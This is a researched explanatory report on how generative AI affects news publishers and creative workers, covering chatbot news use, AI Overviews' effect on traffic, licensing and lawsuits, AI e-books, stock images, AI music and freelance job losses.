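Appel notes that AI companies have leaned towards subscriptions, while most social networks rely on advertising. A company that earns the same fee however long people stay has less reason to keep them scrolling. Subscriptions also bring in money that can be shared with rights holders, as Spotify does, partly because record companies could refuse to license their songs to it. Suno's revenue was running at $300 million a year by the time of Shulman's interview, and much of that comes from amateurs who pay to make songs. YouTube lets people upload for free, though most of them earn nothing.

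Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, are the most hopeful difference between generative AI and social networks in who controls the technology. Dodds and colleagues suggest that newsrooms could use them to depend less on technology companies, and Sanders and Schneier recommend public models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Social media has open alternatives too, such as Mastodon, but they are of little use to someone whose friends are elsewhere, while an open model works just as well with only one user. But an open model doesn't help its user find an audience, and a songwriter who objects to the model can't recall copies from thousands of computers.

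### Is AI more like a camera?

The best argument against the comparison is that generative AI is a tool, while social networks are places. Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the AI video company Runway, says in Amplify Partners' *How Runway revolutionized film production with AI* that "AI is a new camera". NYU Tisch's *ITP Alum Cristóbal Valenzuela, CEO of Runway, Featured in Post Next 50* (2026) reports that he thinks AI will bring an entirely new art form, as photography did, and not just a better way of making the old ones. Shulman compares Suno to the laptops on which teenagers began making beats in their bedrooms. He says people feared a flood of bad music then too, and that there was more bad music, but also more great music and new kinds of stars.

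Desktop publishing is a useful precedent for generative AI. In the mid-1980s, a Macintosh, a laser printer and a program called PageMaker let a small office design its own newsletter. Many typesetters lost their trade, but the companies that sold the equipment didn't choose which newsletters people read or take a share of the newsletters' income. If AI is a similar tool, the lessons about Facebook's power over publishers mostly don't apply, and cheap recording, which helped listeners more than the typical musician, is a better guide.

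The comparison with a camera is largely right for tools such as Suno and Runway, but much less so for AI answers. Unlike a camera, a chatbot that summarises the news selects the information and sources a reader sees. One company can also both supply the creative tool and select what people see, as OpenAI did with Sora.

Even for the tools, the comparison leaves out how people get them. Someone who bought a camera in 1985 could keep using it after the maker went out of business, but users of a generator that runs on a company's computers lose access when the company shuts it down, as Sora's users did. The company can also raise the price or refuse a request. Open-weight models are closer to cameras in this respect.

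Photography's later history is not very reassuring either. Digital cameras brought many capable amateurs into photography, and websites began selling their pictures to publishers and designers. In Wired in 2006, Jeff Howe described a professional who had offered a museum project photographs at $100 to $150 each and lost the sale to iStockphoto, where similar pictures cost about a dollar. Getty Images, the largest seller of such photographs, bought iStockphoto that year for $50 million. Camera makers never controlled the market for pictures, but iStockphoto did much to set prices in it.

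## What has generative AI done to news so far?

Generative AI has so far changed how people reach the news much more than it has changed who reports it. Google's AI summaries reduce clicks on ordinary search results by nearly two fifths when they appear, and most of the publishers who lose those visits have no licensing deal to make up for the loss. AI has made articles cheaper to produce, but there is little evidence that it has brought many new reporters into the business.

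### Cheaper articles, few new reporters

Most journalists who use AI use it for routine tasks. In a Reuters Institute survey of about 1,000 British journalists in late 2024, 56 per cent used AI at work at least once a week, most commonly to transcribe interviews.

Some newspapers also publish text that AI wrote. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 per cent of new articles were partly or entirely written by AI. The newspapers rarely told their readers, and the practice was most common at smaller local outlets. The audit relied on detection software, so the figure is approximate. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list from an outside supplier in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI and hadn't checked the result.

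Large publishers don't seem to have used AI to publish more. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that big news sites did not add articles faster after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They added images and interactive features, which chatbots can't easily copy. Editorial work also made up a growing share of the jobs they advertised. That share can rise while total hiring falls, so this is consistent with the newsroom cuts of 2023 and 2024.

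AI lets one person publish on a scale that used to require a company. In January 2025 Nieman Lab reported that one person ran Good Daily, a group of newsletters for 355 American towns and cities. His software picked out and summarised local stories that other outlets had reported. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found 49 websites by May 2023 that published AI-written news with little human oversight, and more than 1,200 two years later, though these counts don't show whether anyone reads the sites.

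AI could help a lone reporter more by finding things out. At iTromsø, a Norwegian local paper, software reads the documents the municipality publishes and picks out those likely to contain a story. The retired teacher could use something like that, though iTromsø already has a newsroom of reporters. But Medill's latest yearly count of local news start-ups is close to the average since 2022, so if AI is making new ones possible, there are too few so far to noticeably raise the count.

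### Who gets news from chatbots

In early 2026, 10 per cent of respondents to the Digital News Report survey used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called chatbots their main source of news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Growth came mainly from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that weekly use stayed at 6 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Britain, where only 6 per cent of people trust AI answers.

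People who already follow the news closely are the most likely to ask a chatbot about it. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18 per cent do so each week, compared with 7 per cent of people who get news once a day. This group is 22 per cent of respondents but about two fifths of those who use chatbots for news. The most common use is asking a follow-up question about a story.

Fang hopes that AI will explain public affairs to people who can't currently make sense of them. Some of that is happening, since 30 per cent of these users ask chatbots to make news easier to understand. But so far the benefits have gone disproportionately to people who were already well served.

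These figures leave out the AI summaries in search results, which reach far more people. Google puts its version, AI Overviews, above the ordinary links. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites an estimate by the web analytics company Similarweb that 43 per cent of American Google searches produced an AI Overview by mid-2026, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. Google turns them off for some searches about breaking news but shows them for background questions about the same events.

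### Which outlets AI answers cite

AI answers usually name a few sources, and the same outlets tend to recur. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 citations by systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9 per cent were to news sources, and most of those went to a small number of outlets.

Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared how concentrated news outlets' AI citations and web traffic were in 76 countries. The paper used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure used by competition regulators that adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share. Ten equal outlets score 1,000, and a single outlet with the whole market scores 10,000. In the median country, citations were 1.23 times as concentrated as traffic for Grok, 1.57 times for Google's AI Overviews and 2.08 times for Gemini. The increase for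 AI Overviews would be like going from ten equal outlets to six or seven.

AI systems' citations also differ from the existing ranking of outlets. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in only 21 of the 76 countries, and the systems' choices resembled one another more than any system's resembled readers'.

Some of this concentration is almost unavoidable, because an answer with five sources can't spread attention over fifty. Carragher also calculated that if every Google search visit to American news sites went through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations, concentration by owner would rise by 33 per cent. That is more than three times the effect of Paramount's 2026 purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. But most people who read an AI answer don't follow its citations.

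Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied the browsing records of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Visits from ChatGPT were less concentrated on a few sites than visits from Google. But sites funded by advertising got a smaller share of ChatGPT's visits than of Google's, while reference, academic and software sites got a larger share. So the wider spread of visits did not particularly help news publishers.

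The choice of sources matters most where the state controls the press. When people wrote to AI systems in their country's own language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets of similar size, mainly because of Russia and China. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found a similar problem with sanctioned Russian outlets.

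Researchers disagree somewhat about the quality of the sources AI systems cite. Yang found that AI systems rarely cited low-credibility news sites. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which draws on 2.8 million search results, found that AI search linked to more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did, and gave less varied answers. Both findings can be true, since AI search could cite such sources rarely but still more often than ordinary search does.

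### Are the answers right?

The best-known test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages and graded the answers.

MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent contained invented or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. The EBU was still citing this round in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*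 (2026). However, the answers date from mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced those models.

In a newer and narrower test, Suzgun and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions every day for two weeks in February 2026, using that day's BBC stories in six languages, and put them to six chatbots with web search switched on.

| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
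| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

The two tests measured different things, so they don't show that errors fell from 45 per cent to 5 per cent. The EBU's journalists marked whole answers, including their sources. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one fact at a time and supplied five options. When they removed the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 per cent on average. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, which multiple-choice questions don't test.

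The chatbots in the February test were also easily misled by questions with false premises, such as why a council voted to close its library when it had voted to keep it open. On these questions, systems that had been 88 to 96 per cent accurate were 19 to 70 per cent accurate, and the worst accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time.

More than 70 per cent of errors came from chatbots finding the wrong source or none. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79 per cent, and chatbots answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. BBC stories are easy to find online, so chatbots would probably do worse on a small town's news.

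Chatbots can still do better than search engines. For *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and many more people see those.

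### How an AI answer takes a visit away

Many people don't visit the publisher's site when a search page has already answered their question, so the publisher loses the chance to show them adverts or sell them a subscription.

In March 2025 Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. They clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, and on 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1 per cent of visits. They stopped browsing after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one. But Google tends to show summaries for certain kinds of question, and people might have clicked less on those even without a summary.

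Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided that problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third was sent to Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of search.

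Overviews appeared on about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overviews clicked 0.38 ordinary results on average, compared with 0.61 for people whose extension hid them, so the overviews cut clicks by 38 per cent. On searches that would not have produced an overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. In a revised version of the study, the reduction is 39.8 per cent, PPC Land reports.

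People did not search more often when they saw summaries, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. Removing the summaries didn't make people less satisfied with their searches. The summaries reduced visits to websites but not clicks on the adverts in Google's results. The AI Mode group seemed to click on publishers' links even less, but this evidence is weak because many of its members dropped out or got round the extension.

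These numbers allow a rough estimate of the loss to a single site. Suppose a local paper would get 100,000 visits a month without AI summaries, 30,000 of them from Google. If summaries appear on 42 per cent of the searches behind those 30,000 visits and cut clicks by 38 per cent, the paper loses about 4,800 visits. At $20 of advertising per thousand visits, it loses $96 a month. If one visitor in a thousand would have subscribed at $100 a year, it also misses about five subscribers a month, worth $480 in their first year, or five times the lost advertising.

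### How much of the fall in traffic is due to AI?

Search visits have fallen by more than that estimate implies. Visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to Chartbeat. In the example above, AI Overviews removed 16 per cent of visits from Google. So they would explain at most about half of the fall, and probably less, because Google was already showing them at the start of that year and limits them on breaking news.

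Two other estimates are close to the 16 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with versions in other languages, whose readers were less exposed to the summaries, and found that traffic to the English articles fell by about 15 per cent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which visits from Google search fell by a median of 10 per cent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. It also describes an extreme case, The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after losing 90 per cent of its traffic.

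The timing also points to other causes. Zhao and Berman found that direct visits to news sites were already falling before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, while visits from search held steady. Both fell after the launch. But Google also changed its ranking formula in August 2024, so even the later fall in search visits was not all due to AI.

Traffic to local papers' sites halved over four years, which Editor and Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) treats as part of a worsening crisis. The cause of this decline is just as hard to identify. Over roughly the same period, Facebook sent publishers far fewer readers, and the share of people worldwide who are very interested in news fell from 59 to 46 per cent. AI summaries probably explain much of the recent loss of search visits, but they arrived too late to explain most of the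 four-year decline.

Chatbots may also reduce traffic by replacing searches. Shi and colleagues found that people visited another website in 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google queries. The comparison is a little unfair, since many ChatGPT sessions are for tasks such as drafting an email or fixing code. Still, people seem to overestimate how often they click. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42 per cent of those who use chatbots for news said they always or often go on to the original source.

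Households that started using ChatGPT made about 39 per cent fewer ordinary searches five to seven months later. But ChatGPT may not have caused the whole drop, because people choose when to start using it, perhaps because their needs have changed. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts in February 2025, existing users did not make fewer ordinary searches overall, although those who had searched little before did cut back.

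### Who has a licence

The largest known licensing deals belong to large publishers. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay the paper's owner, News Corp, more than $250 million over five years. Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the Times's revenue. The Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, the Guardian and the Washington Post have also signed with OpenAI. Google reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, but their names are not public.

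The United States alone has about 5,400 newspapers, so most of them almost certainly have no deal with an AI company. Some chains have joined revenue-sharing programs, such as the one run by the AI search company Perplexity. In one unusual agreement, OpenAI helped Axios pay to open local newsrooms in four cities in 2025.

Facebook's payments for news favoured large publishers in the same way. Licensing could still become more important if courts decide that AI companies need permission.

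### Where the lawsuits stand

The table covers the main American news cases in early December 2026. Authors, artists and music companies have brought others.

| Case | Main complaint | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times and other publishers v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Copying articles to build and run AI products | Waiting for a ruling on whether the judge can decide without a trial |
| Raw Story v. OpenAI | Stripping author and copyright details from articles | Appeals court revived it on 4 December |
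| Penske Media v. Google, and Chegg v. Google | Making sites supply AI summaries in order to appear in search | Dismissed in 2026, on appeal |

By November 2026, the publishers in the Times case were claiming rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's defence is fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors, including whether the copying harms the market for the original.

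Internal messages may therefore matter a lot. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive". That supports the publishers' claim of harm, but copyright law doesn't necessarily prevent harm from a competing product. The Trump administration has taken OpenAI's side, according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026).

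The Raw Story case may matter more for small outlets. American publishers must register a work before they can sue over its copying, and many small news sites don't. Raw Story, an independent political news site, instead sued OpenAI under a law against removing copyright information. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because she saw no concrete harm. Raw Story (2026) reports that the appeals court has reversed that dismissal, which lets the claim go ahead but doesn't decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

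### Can publishers say no to Google?

Publishers' main complaint about control is that Google both sends them readers and summarises their work. Websites have long been able to stop Google from training its AI models on their pages without losing their place in search results. But until 2026 they could keep their work out of AI Overviews only by giving up search traffic. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told the British competition regulator that this was "not commercially viable". The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025.

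The publishers have better evidence about AI Overviews than Google does, because the randomised experiment found many fewer clicks and no extra searches. Google says the summaries make searching easier and send people to useful pages through their links. This is a reasonable hope, and Google News did help small publishers in a similar way.

In June 2026 the British regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI search features. Google added a setting for this, said that using it would not affect a site's ordinary search ranking, and made it available to websites worldwide on 31 August. Liu then looked for sites that had used the setting by checking which ones still ranked in search but had disappeared from the AI summaries. The study compared about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, with 180,000 that did not.

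Almost no sites used the setting to leave Google's summaries. After a week, Google was still citing more than 99.5 per cent of the crawler-blocking sites with full records, and by mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving. The only site known to have tried the setting belonged to a search marketing firm, which came back after four weeks. Even Penske Media, which had sued Google over the lack of a choice, still appeared in the summaries as often as before.

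A publisher may be unhappy with Google's summaries and still not opt out. If ten outlets report the same vote and one opts out, Google can summarise the other nine, and the one that left loses any clicks the summary would have sent it. Blocking other AI companies can also reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman found that about three quarters of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers, and that large publishers' weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent in the six weeks after they did so.

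In Canada, Meta could remove news because Facebook's users barely missed it. Google has let publishers leave, but it can do without almost any one of them. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns against Google's power, complained that the British rules gave publishers no way to get paid, as Stronach reported for the trade site MediaCat UK. Liu thinks payment, attribution and collective bargaining are more likely to help than each site's right to leave. The right to leave could still strengthen a publisher that is hard to replace, or a group that threatens to leave together. Google must offer control over individual pages by March 2027, which would let a newspaper withhold its investigations but keep its weather reports in.

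## What has generative AI done to creative work so far?

Generative AI has brought far more books, images and songs to market, and buyers have gained somewhat from the extra choice. AI-made images sell well, but most AI-assisted books and AI-made songs have very few readers or listeners. On freelance sites, some paid writing and design work disappeared within months of ChatGPT's launch, and the most successful freelancers lost work too.

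People often treat three findings as one: AI helps less skilled creators most on assigned tasks, more creative work reaches the market, and some paid work disappears. All three can affect the same person. An illustrator might finish a drawing in half the time with AI, find twice as many rival pictures on the site where she sells, and then lose a client who has started making his own. Timing only her drawing would show a gain but miss the added competition and the lost client.

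### Better stories that resemble one another

In *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2023) asked 293 people to write a very short story for young adults. One group wrote unaided, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories.

In the version published in Science Advances in 2024, stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than stories written without AI, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, a rough measure of how publishable they were. The writers had also taken a creativity test, which asked them to name ten words as different from one another as possible. Low scorers gained the most from AI, and raters judged their stories up to 26.6 per cent better written. High scorers gained almost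 nothing, so the gap between the two groups nearly closed.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar the stories were, using software that turns each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Stories by writers with one AI idea were 10.7 per cent more similar to each other than those by unaided writers. Using AI helped individual writers but made the collection as a whole less varied.

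Other researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment in which ideas that people brainstormed with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas they came up with alone. It also cites a comparison in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety as essays by GPT-4. That comparison is less relevant here because GPT-4 wrote its essays alone.

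The loss of variety can be avoided. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports a repeat of the story experiment in which the AI was told to generate ideas as ten different characters. The resulting stories were as varied as those by unaided writers.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed groups that wrote stories over many rounds, building on earlier ones. AI-only groups began with the most varied stories, but their stories became less varied. Groups that mixed people and AI began with about as much variety as all-human groups and ended with the most.

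So the sameness probably comes largely from many people making similar requests to the same system, which is how most people use chatbots. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for testing only a few fixed arrangements of people, tasks and AI systems, so it is hard to say how much ordinary use reduces variety.

AI can also lead good professionals to do worse work. In an experiment with professional illustrators, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found that AI produced a decent picture quickly but made further effort much less worthwhile. A significant number of the illustrators chose to stop early and accept a worse picture. Stopping early may make sense for an illustrator paid by the picture, but clients then get weaker work than the same illustrator could have made.

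### Three times as many e-books

Amazon's monthly listings of new e-books rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) studied this increase in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They used a sample of 330,000 titles and ran AI-detection software on more than 50,000 of them.

Detection software makes mistakes, but a rough check supports these results. If AI accounted for every release above the 2022 level, it would have been involved in about 200,000 of the 300,000 monthly releases, or two thirds, which is close to the software's figure of over 60 per cent. An "AI book" is any book in which the software detected AI, which includes both a guidebook generated in half an hour and a novel with some AI-written passages.

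Reimers and Waldfogel measured readership by the number of ratings a book had received on Amazon, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. AI books received 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month.

Much of that gap reflects who uses AI. More than 40 per cent of new books by authors whose first book came out after 2022 contained AI, compared with about 10 per cent of new books by earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, the less successful were more likely to use it.

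But AI books also did worse than books the same authors wrote without AI, receiving about 35 per cent fewer ratings in 2023. This seems to contradict the story experiment, where AI improved people's work. Doshi and Hauser's writers got an idea from AI and wrote the story themselves, though, while many of these authors let AI write some of the text. The raters in the experiment also had to read the stories, whereas Amazon's customers can ignore a book. And authors may use AI mainly for books they care less about.

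The 200 most-read new books in each category each month were no more widely read than before, but lower-ranked new books were more widely read. AI has so far mostly added books of middling appeal, whereas cheap recording produced new hits. By 2025, though, more AI books were reaching the higher levels of readership.

Readers have still gained something. The table shows how much the AI books added each year to consumer surplus.

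| Year | Share of new e-books with AI detected | Value the AI books added for readers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30% | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 45% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | over 60% at its highest | 7.2% |

The 2025 estimate depends on how willing readers are to swap one book for another. If they are very willing, extra books are worth less to them and the gain falls to 3.2 per cent. If they are less willing, the gain rises to 9.8 per cent.

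Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who had started publishing before AI arrived released more books from 2024 onwards than they had before, and that books made without AI kept about as many readers. This is good evidence that AI has not driven established authors out of self-publishing. It is weaker evidence about their income, because it is based on counts of books and ratings, not earnings. Some authors may be publishing more often because each book now earns less.

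The averages also hide big differences between categories. The number of new travel books each month grew ninefold from its 2022 level. The retired teacher could now publish a guide to the walks around her town after a weekend's work, but it would appear alongside many more new travel titles.

### AI images that people buy

AI work has sold much better in the market for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 one of the largest stock image sites began letting artists sell labelled AI images, except in some categories, such as pictures that include brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared changes in the categories that allowed AI images with changes in those that didn't, much as other economists had compared towns with and without Craigslist. Their sample included 3.2 million images and 62,000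 artists, according to Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win*.

The newest estimates come from Goldberg (2026), a talk summary in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. Some differ a lot from those in the 2025 version.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images each month | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
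| Active artists not using AI | −23% | −29% |
| Images sold | +39% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | large fall | −28% |

Based on the 2026 figures, the site sold about 182 images for every 100 it would have sold without AI. About 110 of the 182, or three fifths, were made with AI, and 72 were made without it. Buyers evidently liked the AI images, or found pictures among them that nobody had offered before. Lower prices don't explain the sales, because the site charges the same for every image and pays every artist 33 per cent of the net price.

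Total sales by artists who didn't use AI fell by almost the same proportion as the number of these artists, so average sales for those who remained hardly changed. But the artists who left were probably the weaker sellers, and their departure would normally raise the average, so a typical artist who stayed and didn't use AI probably sold less. Some of those counted as leaving may have started using AI.

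Specialising may not protect artists for long. In the 2025 version, small markets for unusual subjects switched almost entirely to AI images, while markets for pictures of people continued to include both AI and non-AI images. Goldberg and Lam think the mix persisted partly because the site requires written consent from anyone whose likeness appears, which is harder to arrange for an AI image. The 2026 summary says that artists without AI responded by moving into niches, which may be the same small markets.

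Sales figures may also overstate how much variety buyers gained. Goldberg and Lam first estimated that the variety of images had risen by 28 to 35 per cent, but in the newer analysis, AI images cluster around a narrow range of content.

Artists who post their work for attention rather than sale have also been affected. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese anime and manga. After the launch of a popular image generator, illustrators who did not take up AI as their main tool posted less, partly because their work got less attention from viewers. Comic artists were less affected, because a comic needs the same characters and style in every panel, which was hard to achieve with image generators.

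### Songs that hardly anyone plays

AI-made work has flooded music much more than books or images, but few people listen to the new songs. The streaming service Deezer began counting AI-made tracks in January 2025, when they were roughly 10 per cent of daily uploads, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026). Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 AI tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days in June 2026. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening.

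Most of that listening isn't by people. Deezer found that in 2025 up to 85 per cent of plays of AI tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8 per cent of all plays on the service. If that share still applies, real people listening to AI music account for only about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays on Deezer. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports similar figures for Apple Music, where AI tracks make up a third of new uploads but under 0.5 per cent of listening.

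Streaming services usually pay artists from a shared pool according to how often their songs are played, so fraudsters upload cheaply made songs and use software to play them. If a service divides $1 million among 100 million plays, each play earns one cent. Adding 2 million fake plays cuts that to about 0.98 cents, so the fraudsters collect roughly $19,600 and everyone else loses about 2 per cent of their income from the service. Deezer says it removes the fraudulent plays it detects before dividing the money, so musicians lose little there, but they could lose more on services that detect less fraud.

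Deezer's figures depend on its own detection software, which it also sells to others. It says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Even if the true error rates were ten times as high, on a day with 90,000 tracks of each kind the software would miss about 1,800 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 90 human ones, which would not change the overall picture. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI. That figure may include songs that people made with some help from AI.

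Listening to AI music on Deezer is low partly because the company keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so its figures are less informative about whether people like AI music. Deezer also plans to add an option by the end of 2026 that lets users hide AI tracks from search results.

Many people listen to AI music without realising. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 57 per cent of about 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their library. In a survey of eight countries, 74 per cent of people who stream music thought they had none. The 57 per cent includes people with only one AI track, though, and a single popular playlist could explain many of these cases.

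In an earlier Deezer survey, 97 per cent of people couldn't correctly sort two AI songs and one human song. Someone guessing at random on each song would get all three right one time in eight, so respondents did worse than chance, and the songs were probably unusually misleading. The result still suggests that many listeners would be unable to avoid AI music by ear alone.

So far, newcomers using AI have got their music onto streaming services but attracted very little attention, and there is little sign that listeners have gained much either. In 2024 CISAC, which represents the organisations that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, forecast that AI could put nearly a quarter of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC has a stake in the result, and the listening figures for 2026 don't yet show an effect anywhere near that size. But streaming royalties are only part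 of musicians' income. A composer who writes background music for adverts could lose work to a song generator even if no AI track appeared on Deezer.

### Freelance jobs

The clearest evidence of lost paid work comes from websites where clients hire freelancers for short jobs. Clients there can stop hiring immediately, so changes show up much sooner than among salaried staff.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, writers, editors and proofreaders saw their monthly jobs fall by 2 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent, relative to freelancers whose work ChatGPT could not easily do. Designers and artists had almost identical losses after the image generators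 DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

The average freelancer in the data earned about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2 per cent loss was only about $10 a month. But the losses came within half a year and were still growing when the data ended, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, by the same researchers.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, found a much larger effect on another big freelancing site. Within eight months of ChatGPT's launch, clients posted 21 per cent fewer writing and coding jobs, relative to jobs that need manual skills. Image generators cut postings for image-making jobs by 17 per cent.

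The two results can both be right, because one counts jobs per freelancer and the other counts total jobs. Suppose a site has 1,000 writing jobs a month and 500 writers, or two jobs each. If the number of jobs falls by 21 per cent to 790 and 97 writers leave, the remaining 403 get 1.96 jobs each, only 2 per cent fewer. Hui and colleagues had data only on freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023, so their figures leave out anyone who had already closed their account.

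Hui and colleagues found that more skilled freelancers, judged by their records and past earnings, lost at least as much as others, and probably more. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* quotes Hui as saying that every 1 per cent of extra past earnings went with a further 1.7 per cent fall in monthly income. That can't be true across the whole range, because anyone who had earned 60 per cent more than the average would have lost everything, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

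The story experiment suggests an explanation. If AI lifts weak writers close to the level of strong ones, clients have less reason to pay extra for a strong one, so a tool that helps beginners in an experiment can hurt experts in the market. Even beginners may not benefit for long, because clients can use the same AI without hiring anyone.

Other evidence is more favorable to skilled workers. Demirci and colleagues found that the writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid, though more freelancers competed for each one. Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that freelancers with routine skills have lost out while those with complex expertise have adapted. A good reputation is not the same as hard-to-copy skills, since a freelancer can have an excellent record at routine work such as proofreading.

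### Illustrators, translators and people who work in film

Results for whole professions are less clear. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2026) used official US data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect less. He found little sign that earnings in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 2023, and mixed results for employment.

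That seems to conflict with the freelance studies, but most of these workers are not on sites like Upwork, and employers replace salaried staff slowly. His measure of exposure is also based on language models such as ChatGPT, so it may be of little use for judging the effects on illustrators, who compete mainly with image generators.

In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed nearly 800 of its members. About a quarter of the illustrators and more than a third of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Members who had lost work had more reason to reply, so the true shares were probably lower.

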